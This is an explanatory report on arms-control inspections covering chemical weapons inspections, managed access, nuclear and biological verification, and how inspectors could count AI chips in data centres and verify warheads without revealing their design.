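Routine inspections are calmer because nobody has accused the host of anything. The UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that these inspections mainly check whether a plant's declaration is accurate. The amount of notice depends on how dangerous the chemicals are. Sites with the most dangerous group, which includes nerve agents, get at least 24 hours' notice before the team enters the country. Plants handling chemicals with some commercial use get at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches the site, and other chemical plants get at least 120 hours. Inspections have no time limit for the first group, but may last up to 96 hours for the second and 24 hours for the third.

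Usually two to four inspectors come. Two British officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down escort them. The company explains what it makes, shows the inspectors round and opens its records. The inspectors then do a mass balance, a check that the quantities made and bought match the quantities used, sold, lost and thrown away. A shortfall might mean someone has diverted chemicals to a weapons programme. Inspectors do not operate the plant's equipment, and its staff take any samples. Before the inspectors leave, the officials check that the inspectors' computer drives are blank and that they are taking no documents without the company's consent.

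The guide offers companies nearly the same protective measures as Part X but tells them to use these sparingly. A company that routinely covers things up "will cause suspicions" and get more questions. If limited access or missing records leave the inspectors unable to confirm compliance, they may report an "uncertainty", which suggests to every member state that Britain is breaking the treaty. The company could then face prosecution at home, so it has reason to satisfy the inspectors even if it cares little about the treaty.

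For some plants, the OPCW and the government settle the details in advance in a facility agreement. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, another part of the treaty, requires such agreements to specify

- which areas inspectors may enter and what they may do there,
- how they may take and analyse samples,
- which records they may see,
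- which instruments they may use, including any for continuous monitoring, and
- how the site will store confidential information.

Within these boundaries, a later challenge inspection must be unimpeded. Managed access applies to anything beyond them. Lawyers and engineers can therefore argue about a sensitive room months ahead, instead of at the door while inspectors wait, which is why the chemical industry strongly supported facility agreements. But an agreement also shows where a plant's secrets are. Greco reports that Sweden proposed dropping the agreements because of their cost, and pointed out that the OPCW would then not have to store detailed information about each plant.

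The OPCW has completed at least 3,000 industry inspections, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW reaches three thousand industry inspections milestone*. Britain has had 227 inspections of all kinds since 1997, a total calculated from figures in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Five took place in 2025, including three at ordinary chemical plants, and all five ended without unresolved issues. This record is good evidence that foreign inspectors can work regularly inside private plants when the host wants to pass the inspection. It is weaker evidence that secrets stay protected, because a count of completed inspections does not include leaks, and a company may never discover that a competitor has obtained its process.

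### Managed access in nuclear inspections

The IAEA adopted managed access in its Model Additional Protocol of 1997, after it had failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the Gulf War. States that accept the protocol let inspectors visit places beyond those where the state has declared nuclear material. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, but can give as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. The host may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, information that would help others to build nuclear weapons, or the safety and security of the site. These arrangements must not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

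The nuclear protocol strikes the same basic bargain as the chemical treaty, but it has no comparable list of measures and no timetable for negotiating a perimeter. The agency also decides when to request access, so no government has to accuse another in public. But the United States accepted the protocol with a right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. A similar exclusion in an AI agreement would exempt military clusters.

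An inspection agency can also keep too much confidential. Writing before the protocol existed, Greco found few serious allegations of misconduct against IAEA staff. The main complaint was that the agency released too little information, too late, about countries that might be seeking nuclear weapons.

### What the trial inspections found

Before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, several governments rehearsed inspections on their own territory. Britain held four at military sites using random selective access. It concluded that inspectors could inspect effectively without learning confidential information, even where it stored nuclear weapons. According to Greco, other trials found that modern instruments could check an ammunition depot without exposing its secrets. East Germany proposed inspecting in stages, with each more intrusive step depending on the results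 of the last, and the United States tested this approach twice.

John Walker of the British Foreign Office later told Tucker's workshop that Britain's trials had found no building so sensitive that the host could not offer some form of access, provided that staff had prepared the site carefully. He also advised staff to find out answers they did not know instead of guessing, and to be open about everything that was not secret. But when hosts seemed too helpful, the inspectors suspected that someone was leading them away from something.

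These findings are encouraging, especially since nuclear weapon stores are among the most sensitive military sites. But they are governments' judgements of their own rehearsals. In a national trial, the inspectors have little reason to steal secrets and the hosts have no real violation to conceal. The British exercises mainly aimed to find ways of protecting secrets, so they are better evidence about how to do that than about whether managed access would catch a determined cheat.

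Later trials, in countries including Brazil, India, Pakistan and South Africa, sometimes involved OPCW staff but used teams of only about ten. Tucker's workshop considered a harder case, in which 30 inspectors had to reach a fictional 700-acre chemical complex. Transport was the first difficulty, because the two airlines serving the country had only ten free seats on each flight.

### Why no state has asked for a challenge inspection

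No real team has had to solve that problem. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirms that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. A first request would be major news, and the press had reported none by early December 2026.

The lack of such inspections might be a sign of success, because a threat that stops states from cheating doesn't have to be carried out. The treaty's negotiators did intend inspections as a deterrent, though nobody can count the weapons programmes that governments decided not to start. But deterrence failed in Syria. The country joined the treaty in 2013 and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile, yet Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). The OPCW (2026)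 has since obtained more evidence that his government hid the extent of its programme.

Governments have also suspected violations without requesting an inspection. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. No government requested an inspection even after the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, in which a gas cylinder dropped from a Syrian government helicopter killed about 43 people, according to Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

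Tucker suggests several reasons. A request has to include evidence, which may expose an intelligence source, and the accused state may retaliate by demanding an inspection of its own. The inspection might also be inconclusive. Tucker thought inspectors would be unlikely to find filled shells and might at best find a pattern of discrepancies. A government that had staked its reputation on the accusation would then have to persuade others that the pattern meant guilt.

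States also had less confrontational options. At states' request, the OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain to deal with the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. In November 2025 and January 2026, after Assad's fall, its teams visited eight undeclared Syrian sites with officials of the new government. These missions show that inspectors can reach undeclared places without a challenge inspection, though in Syria this required a new government that wanted the truth to come out.

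Political reluctance explains the record better than deterrence. There is no sign that the protective measures discourage governments, but the fear of retaliation suggests that governments don't fully trust those measures. A state confident that managed access would protect its own bases would have little to fear from a counter-inspection.

This reluctance is more damaging because the OPCW's permanent staff cannot open an investigation themselves, as the OPCW (2025) reminded its members. An investigation happens only if one government is willing to accuse another. The joint secretariat in Daley's AI proposal could request access itself, which would make a visit more likely, but with only two member states it might find it hard to act against either. Regular visits to randomly chosen sites would not require an accusation.

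A procedure that nobody uses is also poorly maintained. By May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 member states had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies for the team, even though the treaty requires both. In November 2026, the OPCW also lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full, and its new head told staff that operational activities would pause in December, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

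### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began to negotiate a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations, with managed access to protect secrets. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

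American drug companies had campaigned against much of it. Their trade association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits to plants that nobody had accused of a violation, because it feared the visits would expose its members' trade secrets. The fear had a basis, since a drug company may have spent years developing the microbe that makes its product, and a swab from a fermentation tank could pick up living cells that a competitor could grow. By contrast, the main Western chemical associations had supported a chemical weapons treaty in principle, on condition that it protected their confidential information, and had met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva. Greco thought this involvement could help build support for the treaty at home.

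AI companies may resist visits that a maker of bulk chemicals would accept, because model weights are easy to copy. Negotiators would be wise to involve these companies early.

The United States had other objections to the protocol besides the risk to trade secrets. It said the protocol would endanger national security, including its programmes for defence against germ weapons. It also refused to accept the looser export controls on biological materials and equipment that some developing countries wanted from the protocol. The administration of George W. Bush was sceptical of multilateral arms control in general.

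The most basic objection was that the inspections would not catch cheats. A weapons maker can grow a large batch of bacteria from a tiny sample within days, using the same equipment as a vaccine factory, and then sterilise the tanks. Inspectors may therefore find no large stockpile and no material missing from the accounts. The companies' opposition probably made this worse, because weaker visits were easier for industry to accept but less likely to find anything, and critics could then dismiss the whole scheme as ineffective. Even if trade secrets had been perfectly protected, the United States would still have doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons plant from a vaccine factory.

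## Visiting a data centre and confirming how many chips it holds

Chips are easier to check than germ weapons because they are solid objects that have serial numbers and sit in racks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks inspectors could begin counting them almost immediately. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification work says this would need only current technology and physical access to data centres, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaties.

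No inspector has yet visited a data centre under an international agreement to confirm how many chips it holds. Proposals for AI inspections describe some of the steps, and the rest would have to come from chemical and nuclear inspections.

### The steps of a visit

| Step | What the host may hide | What it must show instead | Origin of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Customers, models and current work | The site's location and its chips' type, number and identifiers | AI proposals |
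| Facility agreement | Equipment unrelated to AI chips | Building plans, a route and a list of what it will cover | Chemical practice |
| Notice | Screens and papers, which staff can put away | A record of everything that enters or leaves | Chemical and nuclear practice, with a 24-hour limit from an AI proposal |
| Perimeter | Loads too small to hold a chip | The contents of all other loads | Chemical and nuclear practice; an AI proposal adds searches of people |
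| Escorted walk | Network cabinets and customers' names | Every room on the plan, if only from the doorway | Chemical and nuclear practice |
| Count | Everything in a rack except the chips' tags | The tags of chips picked at random | Random samples from AI proposals, covers from nuclear practice |
| Departure | Anything the inspectors noted that is irrelevant | A signed record of the count and any disagreement | Chemical practice |

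*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, has the most detailed rules for a declaration. They would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each government would register where its clusters are, how their chips are connected, and the chips' type, number and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, because otherwise a host could report working chips as broken and send them to a secret site.

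Much of the facility agreement for a data centre would be about touching the equipment. A chip usually sits under a heat sink or a water-cooled plate, so inspectors can't read its markings without shutting down the server, which a customer may have paid to run without a break. The agreement might let inspectors read a label on the outside of most servers and have a few opened.

For a challenge inspection, the MIRI draft gives the host 24 hours to open the site, compared with up to five days under the chemical treaty. Speed matters because a host that has moved chips to a secret site will want to bring them back in time for the count, whereas the operator of a cheating chemical plant will want to remove things before the inspectors come. Somebody therefore has to watch what enters the site as well as what leaves it, from the moment the host learns of the visit. New START, the last treaty to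 limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, addressed a similar problem by requiring the host to stop moving missiles soon after inspectors had named a base.

The draft's rule for approving challenge inspections has a serious weakness. An inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto a visit to its own sites. No single government can do that under the chemical weapons treaty. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

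The draft would let foreign officials search people as well as vehicles leaving the site. The chemical treaty does not allow searches of people. The 125 servers that hold 1,000 H100 chips weigh about 16 tonnes, so a host would need lorries to move them. But the chips alone would fit in a van, and an employee could carry a few in a rucksack.

During the walk, the escorts might cover the network cabinets, because the pattern of cables shows how the chips work together. If they keep a room shut, they have to offer other evidence about what is inside. A working cluster needs thick power cables and a lot of cooling, so the host might let the inspectors look at the outside of the room's walls to see that neither goes in.

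### Counting covered objects

New START shows how inspectors can count things they are not allowed to see. The treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited deployed warheads, and one missile can carry several. The host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and they picked a missile to check. The host's crew then exposed the missile's front section and covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects without seeing their design. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check this with a radiation detector.

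The covers had to be small enough for inspectors to count the warheads reliably. Under START I, an earlier treaty with similar visits, the United States complained that some Russian covers made it hard to tell how many warheads were underneath.

Inspection visits had a good record under New START. The United States and Russia could each make up to 18 a year, and together they made more than 300. The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

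A host could put similar covers over its racks, with openings that show only a tag on each chip or server. New START's inspectors only had to worry that a missile carried more warheads than declared, because a host that put a cover over nothing would have used up part of its own limit. But a chip declaration can be too high as well as too low. A host that declares 10,000 chips may have 14,000 in the building, or it may have 9,000 there and another 1,000 at a secret site, with dummies in the empty places that counting covers would not reveal.

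The tag therefore has to belong to a real chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers would not stop a determined cheat, who could print the same number on a dummy. They suggest giving each chip an identity that is hard to copy, such as a secret key stored inside it. An inspector's device could then send the chip a random number and check that the chip used the right key to reply. Many AI chips already have some version of this, but it is unclear whether a government with physical access could extract the key. Scher and Thiergart expect a secure version to take one to three years. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on tamper-evident seals and having some servers opened.

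Serial numbers are also sensitive, because they can be used to trace a chip's supplier. The MIRI draft would list them openly in the register, but hashes could keep most of them secret. Before the visit, the host would join each serial number to a long random number, compute the hash of the pair and give the inspectors the list of hashes. When the inspectors picked an entry, the host would reveal the serial number and random number used to make it. The inspectors would hash these to check that they matched the entry, then look for that serial number on the chip. The host could not alter an entry after learning that the inspectors had picked it, and a sample of 300 chips would reveal only 300 serial numbers.

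The random numbers are necessary because serial numbers are short. A 13-digit number has only ten trillion possible values, and a computer testing ten billion hashes a second could try them all in about 17 minutes.

However, the random numbers also hide duplicates. A host could list one chip at two sites with a different random number each time, so the two entries would look like different chips. It could then move the chip from one site to the other between visits. To prevent this, inspectors could visit both sites at the same time, or the agreement could freeze all transfers until the inspections were finished.

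### How many chips to check

Nobody needs to check every chip. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors look for a random sample of the chips they expect to find. If a share f of the declared chips is false and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false chip is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose a host declares 100,000 chips, but 1,000 of the entries (1 per cent) are false because those chips are somewhere else. Each entry that inspectors pick at random has a 99 per cent chance of being genuine. The chance that 300 picks are all genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry.

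The number of picks inspectors need depends heavily on the share of false entries and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 10 per cent of entries were false, 29 picks would be enough. If only 0.1 per cent were false, inspectors would need about 2,950. Negotiators therefore have to decide how many missing chips they can tolerate. One thousand H100 chips would need about 15 months to do the training run that 5,000 could do in 90 days. A gap of 1,000 chips may be tolerable at one site, but not if the host hides as many at each of 50 sites and links them together.

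These figures hold only if an inspector always recognises a false chip. If the inspector mistakes a good dummy for a real chip half the time, the sample has to double to about 600.

A host would probably concentrate its dummies in a few racks. Suppose the chips are in racks of 72, as in one of Nvidia's recent designs, and the 1,000 false ones fill about 14 of the 1,389 racks. If the inspectors check every chip in each rack they select, they need about 268 racks, or some 19,300 chips, for the same 95 per cent confidence. Most of that work is wasted, because the chips in a rack are then all real or all false, and checking one is enough. A sample of 300 individual chips still gives 95 per cent confidence, however the host arranges the dummies. The host would have to open about 270 racks, roughly as many as before, but the inspectors would read only 300 tags instead of 19,300. At ten minutes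 a rack, four teams could finish in about 11 hours.

Checking a sample from the host's list can only reveal missing chips. To find extra chips, the inspectors also have to pick places on the floor and check that the chips there are on the list. If the host with 14,000 chips had declared 10,000 and left the rest in ordinary racks, inspectors who checked nine random positions would have a 95 per cent chance of finding an undeclared chip.

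Neither side should choose the sample alone. The host would steer the inspectors away from any dummy chips, and the inspectors might pick whichever rack they were most curious about. Each side could instead bring a secret number in a sealed envelope, and an agreed formula would turn the two numbers into a list of chips to check.

Exceptions can invalidate the sampling calculation. If the host may keep 5 per cent of its racks shut, it can put all 1,000 false entries in those racks, and inspectors will not find any of them by sampling the others. It would be safer to let the host cover sensitive racks more fully but keep their tags eligible for random selection.

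There is nothing special about 95 per cent. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, points out that a rational host will cheat if its chance of being caught is below

gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

By this rule, a 95 per cent chance of being caught deters a host unless it expects to gain more than 19 times what it would lose. A government that believes a secret model would bring a decisive advantage might expect such a gain, and deterring it would then require a larger sample or a harsher penalty.

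Inspectors can also spread the work over several visits. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calculates how many chips to sample for traces of a forbidden training run, counting every round of sampling during the run. The same reasoning applies to missing chips. If 1 per cent are missing all year, four visits of 75 chips give the same 95 per cent chance of detecting this as one visit of 300, with less disruption each time. But the inspectors may not find out until the fourth visit, and the method fails if the host can bring the chips back whenever it gets notice of a visit.

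### Short-notice visits or resident inspectors

A count shows only what is on site that day. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker recommends frequent short-notice visits at random times, with random sampling once inspectors are inside. Because the host can't predict when inspectors will come, it has to keep its declaration accurate all the time.

The alternative is to have inspectors live beside the site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The inspectors stayed outside the factory and checked departing vehicles that were large enough to carry a banned missile, so the host could keep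 almost everything about its production secret.

At a data centre, resident inspectors could count the chips once and then keep the count up to date by recording every chip that came or went. But the gate would be harder to watch than the one at Votkinsk, where a missile could leave only in a large vehicle. Resident inspectors would also learn more than visiting ones. After a year, they would know when new equipment usually arrives and when the staff work late.

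Inspections could also require a large staff. Thirty inspectors at each of the 50 largest sites would total 1,500, while the OPCW has about 100 for the whole world. America's nuclear regulator has only two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, but they focus mainly on safety, and the plant's owner is not a rival government.

Cameras could replace most resident inspectors. Scher and Thiergart would have both sides monitor the gates and point cameras at the chips, mainly to show that nobody removes, adds or alters them. The IAEA already runs more than 1,400 cameras. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with visits as a backup. This seems the best arrangement for most sites, though a camera in a server hall may record things the host would have covered before a visit. Resident inspectors may be justified at a few of the largest clusters,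 where a host could do the most damage between visits.

### Inspectors from a rival or from an institution

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has a database of 99 arrangements for checking compliance with arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time (58 of 61 arrangements, according to Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues in *Who Watches?*). In multilateral treaties, the parties do 53 per cent of the checking themselves, a body created by the treaty does 26 per cent, and an existing outside body does 21 per cent.

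The 95 per cent is a share of arrangements, and one treaty can contain several. Many of the 61 probably come from a handful of agreements between Washington and Moscow that borrowed heavily from one another. These agreements show what two nuclear rivals preferred, which is relevant to a US-China agreement, but they do not show that the parties' own inspectors were better at finding violations.

Chennery and colleagues also found that institutions carry out 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections, but only 21 per cent of all arrangements. They conclude that an institution's credibility matters most when one state suspects another. This is plausible, since third countries may dismiss an accusation from a rival's own team. But a treaty can provide for challenge inspections that never happen, as the chemical treaty does, so these numbers are weak evidence of how institutions perform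 in a real dispute.

A rival's inspectors have the strongest motive to find cheating, and their own government will believe them, but they also have the strongest motive to spy. The MIRI draft would allow only inspectors whom both the accusing and the accused state have approved. This keeps out known intelligence officers, but a host could also use it to reject inspectors for being too skilled.

Institutions have trouble recruiting as well. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This gap would matter less for counting chips than for judging what a model can do, because reading tags and recognising a dummy server takes a good hardware technician rather than an AI researcher.

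For a bilateral agreement, the parties' own inspectors seem the natural choice for routine counts. If the covers and the random draw work, a rival's team learns little more than a team from an institution would. An institution becomes more attractive as more countries join, because dozens of governments could not all inspect one another.

### Separate sites for AI

All of this is easier if the site contains only AI chips. Scher and Thiergart advise keeping them apart from military installations and other computers. This would protect secrets and help inspectors check the chip count against the site's power use, which is harder when other work adds a large and changing load. They estimate that governments could separate the sites in one to two years, but they assume a political effort as intense as the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

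START I set a precedent for separating items that inspectors might confuse. It barred the parties from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites, where inspectors might have confused them with space rockets. The MIRI draft would require only that governments "aim to avoid" mixing AI chips with other computers, and its commentary concedes that separating them may not be worth the inconvenience.

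Some military clusters will stay where they are, and the draft would give foreign inspectors less access to them and use more automated monitoring. A defence ministry would probably not agree otherwise, but this would give a host with chips to hide good reason to keep them at its most sensitive sites. The count at those sites needs to be at least as strict as elsewhere, even if fewer inspectors enter them.

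### Checking the count against the building

A data centre's electricity use gives a rough check on the number of chips. Parshall estimates that an H100 uses about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server, and that cooling adds between 30 and 110 per cent. A site running 100,000 H100s would therefore draw 130 to 210 megawatts, and a site that draws 170 megawatts might have between 81,000 and 131,000. From that reading, inspectors could tell that a host declaring 50,000 chips had understated its total, but not that 1,000 chips were missing. Wasil, Reed and colleagues similarly expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024).

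Meters on the racks' own supply would remove the uncertainty about cooling. Inspectors would still have to know how hard the chips were running and the mix of models, because newer ones do more work per kilowatt. Chips that are switched off use no power, so the meters would miss them. The check also puts the host's secrets at risk, since a detailed record of power use can reveal what the chips are doing. A single average for the day of the visit would reveal much less.

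Cooling provides a second estimate, because nearly all the electricity that enters a server comes out as heat. Water that warms by 10°C carries away about 42 kilowatts for each litre per second of flow, so 100 megawatts of servers need roughly 2,400 litres a second. An error of only 0.1°C in the measured rise shifts the result by 1 per cent, or about 1,000 chips. This estimate is therefore no more exact than the one based on power, but a host that tampered with its electricity meters would also have to falsify the water readings to match. The inspectors would also learn how the cooling plant works and how much spare capacity it has, which could be useful to a saboteur.

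These measurements are more useful for finding a hidden room than for counting chips. The power entering the site should equal the total used by the known halls, cooling plant and offices. If 170 megawatts go in and the inspectors can account for only 168, something is using the other two megawatts, enough for more than 1,000 H100 chips. Parshall found that two meters on either side of a transformer at the California Institute of Technology agreed to within about 0.02 per cent. But that load was only about a megawatt, and nobody has shown the same precision across a whole data centre. Parshall leaves the search for chips hidden inside declared sites to later work.

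Building plans narrow the search further. Inspectors could check the building against its plans, as the IAEA checks that a nuclear plant matches its declared design. They could measure the halls, compare them with the outside walls and look for pipes or cables that the plans do not explain. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100 chips take up at least 4,000 square metres. At that density, 1,000 chips would need about 200 square metres, which would be hard to hide in a building that inspectors have measured, although denser racks need far less space. The plans also show the weak points in a site's power supply, so the host might let inspectors study them only on the premises.

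Finally, the inspectors can compare the count with invoices and delivery records from the host's suppliers. These may reveal prices and the suppliers' names, but the host could black out both and leave the dates and quantities visible.

### Chips at other sites

If a host declares 100,000 chips and inspectors confirm every one, the count would still not reveal another 50,000 in a warehouse the host never mentioned.

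Finding those chips is much harder than counting the declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI has traced only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific buildings. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But satellites reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. As better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of the system to fail.

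Random inspections of ordinary buildings could find hidden chips. Parshall considers a cheat who spreads a training run of 10²⁶ operations over about 130 groups of 16 chips, each inside a larger business whose electricity use hides it. The United States has roughly 235,000 places where such a group might escape notice. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one group within two years. A run a tenth of that size would require about 24,000 a year, close to the 30,000 that America's workplace safety regulator carries out. These estimates assume that inspectors find the chips whenever they visit the right building, and that the government running the power grid wants them found. Foreign inspectors could not rely on the electricity meters of a government that was hiding the chips itself.

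Inspectors can use the counts to look for hidden sites by adding them up and comparing the total with factory records. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. If those factories' records showed that a country had received a million chips, and inspectors had counted 930,000 at its declared sites and certified the destruction of 20,000, the inspectors would know that 50,000 were missing. Such records are incomplete for chips already sold. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China but doesn't know which companies have them.

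## How warheads can be checked without revealing their design

A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would give a host a reason to pass off dummies as warheads, which New START did not. The host would get credit for every object it took apart, so it could hand over fakes and keep the real weapons.

Inspectors could detect fake warheads by their radiation. Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays, and each isotope, or variant of an element, emits them at its own set of energies. A detector that sorts gamma rays by energy produces a spectrum whose peaks show which isotopes are present. But the relative heights of the peaks also reveal design secrets, including the exact mix of isotopes. Because outer layers absorb low-energy gamma rays more than high-energy ones, the peaks also give clues about what material surrounds the plutonium and how thick that material is.

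In the 1989 Black Sea Experiment, the Soviet Union let American scientists measure the gamma spectrum of one of its nuclear weapons. The resulting papers are probably still the most precise public source on how a real warhead is built, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026). Few governments would allow such a measurement today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries build nuclear weapons, so they could not show such data to an international team, even one they trusted.

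### From the detector to the light

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked in the Trilateral Initiative on ways for IAEA inspectors to check plutonium from weapons programmes while it was still in secret shapes. Shea (2001), who headed the IAEA office responsible, writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the experts considered every measurement method they could think of and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors had the raw data. They therefore agreed that inspectors would learn only whether each result was above or below a published value.

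The information barrier known as the AVNG combines ordinary nuclear instruments with equipment that hides their readings. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes its parts.

1. Staff place a closed container in a shielded chamber. A germanium detector records its gamma rays, and a second instrument counts neutrons, noting which ones arrive in close bursts because they came from the same splitting nucleus.
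2. Computers in a shielded cabinet use the gamma peaks to work out the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons. Most of the neutrons come from plutonium-240, so the neutron count gives the mass of that isotope. If the container holds 30 grams of it and the ratio is 0.06, there must also be 30 ÷ 0.06 = 500 grams of plutonium-239.
3. Another component compares these results with the agreed thresholds.
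4. A one-way link carries a yes or no for each threshold to a display outside the cabinet.

Most of the remaining design features keep the secret data from leaking in other ways. Metal shielding blocks radio signals. The computers have no hard drives, their software is stored on read-only chips, and the secret data stay in memory that is erased when the power goes off. Operators can only press a few buttons. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power, which erases the data.

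Inspectors, in turn, worry that a box that shows them only a green light might be rigged to show green every time. The AVNG therefore has an open mode, in which inspectors measure plutonium that is not secret and examine all the data. For secret items, it switches to a secure mode that gives only yes or no. The circuits that control the mode supply power to the measuring equipment but send it no other signal, so the equipment should work the same way in both modes. However, the open samples cannot closely resemble a weapon part. Shea considered the agency's most challenging task to be authentication, which means assuring inspectors that the equipment's results are genuine.

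### Attributes and templates

The AVNG performs an attribute check, which tests for agreed general properties. The Trilateral Initiative chose three: plutonium is present, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and the mass of plutonium is above a threshold. This method is convenient because nobody has to bring a real warhead for comparison.

A fake can pass a check that only compares a warhead's properties with set thresholds. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host that knows the thresholds also knows exactly which fakes will pass. Suppose the mass threshold is 500 grams and a real weapon contains 4 kilograms of plutonium. The host could recast one weapon's plutonium as seven lumps of about 570 grams each. All of them would pass, and the host would get credit for seven warheads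 after giving up the plutonium of one.

Negotiators could raise the threshold or add more attributes, but a list detailed enough to exclude every fake would itself be secret. The equipment may also limit how high the threshold can be set. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built a portable attribute checker called TRADS that estimates the minimum mass of plutonium from gamma rays alone. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, warns that the TRADS threshold might have to be considerably lower than the true mass.

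A template check instead compares each object with a recording of a trusted one. Sandia's second device, TRIS, divides the gamma spectrum into 16 energy bands, ignores two that vary too much and compares the rest with the template. It tolerates a difference of 1 per cent in the band with uranium-235's main peak, but 20 per cent in the band for americium-241, because the amount of americium in plutonium varies. A small lump of plutonium would be very unlikely to reproduce the whole pattern. TRIS adds a digital signature to each template so both sides can check later that nobody has altered it.

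The signature cannot show that the first object was a warhead. If it was a fake, every identical fake will pass and the real warheads will fail. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) suggest that inspectors arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen launch site and pick a warhead from a missile on active duty. A state relies on those missiles to deter attack, so arming them with dummies would be a large risk. But the inspectors would have to keep track of the warhead until it was measured, and Vavrek and colleagues say that confirming the first warhead is real remains an unsolved problem. The parties would also need a new template for each warhead design.

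Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have tried to verify warheads without a template. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, they trained a neural network on simulated neutron measurements of real and fake warheads. The fakes included one with uranium enriched to 49 per cent instead of 96 per cent, and one with 4 of its 12 kilograms of uranium missing. The network also classified loose pieces of uranium as real if they had the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's. Lyu and colleagues consider this a success because it suggests that the network does not depend on the secret design. It also makes the method an attribute check, so a host could pass without presenting a warhead, although it would have to give up as much weapon-grade uranium as a real one contains.

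AI inspectors would have a similar choice between attribute and template checks. An attribute check could test whether a cluster did more than an agreed amount of computation. A template check could compare the cluster's power use with a recording of a known training run, but somebody would have to vouch for the recorded run.

### What governments have built

The Trilateral Initiative held 98 joint events in six years, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference paper. American engineers showed a first prototype device at Los Alamos in June 1999. It was partly an experiment in how to build such a device. Some functions ran on a desktop computer and others on a small custom-made one.

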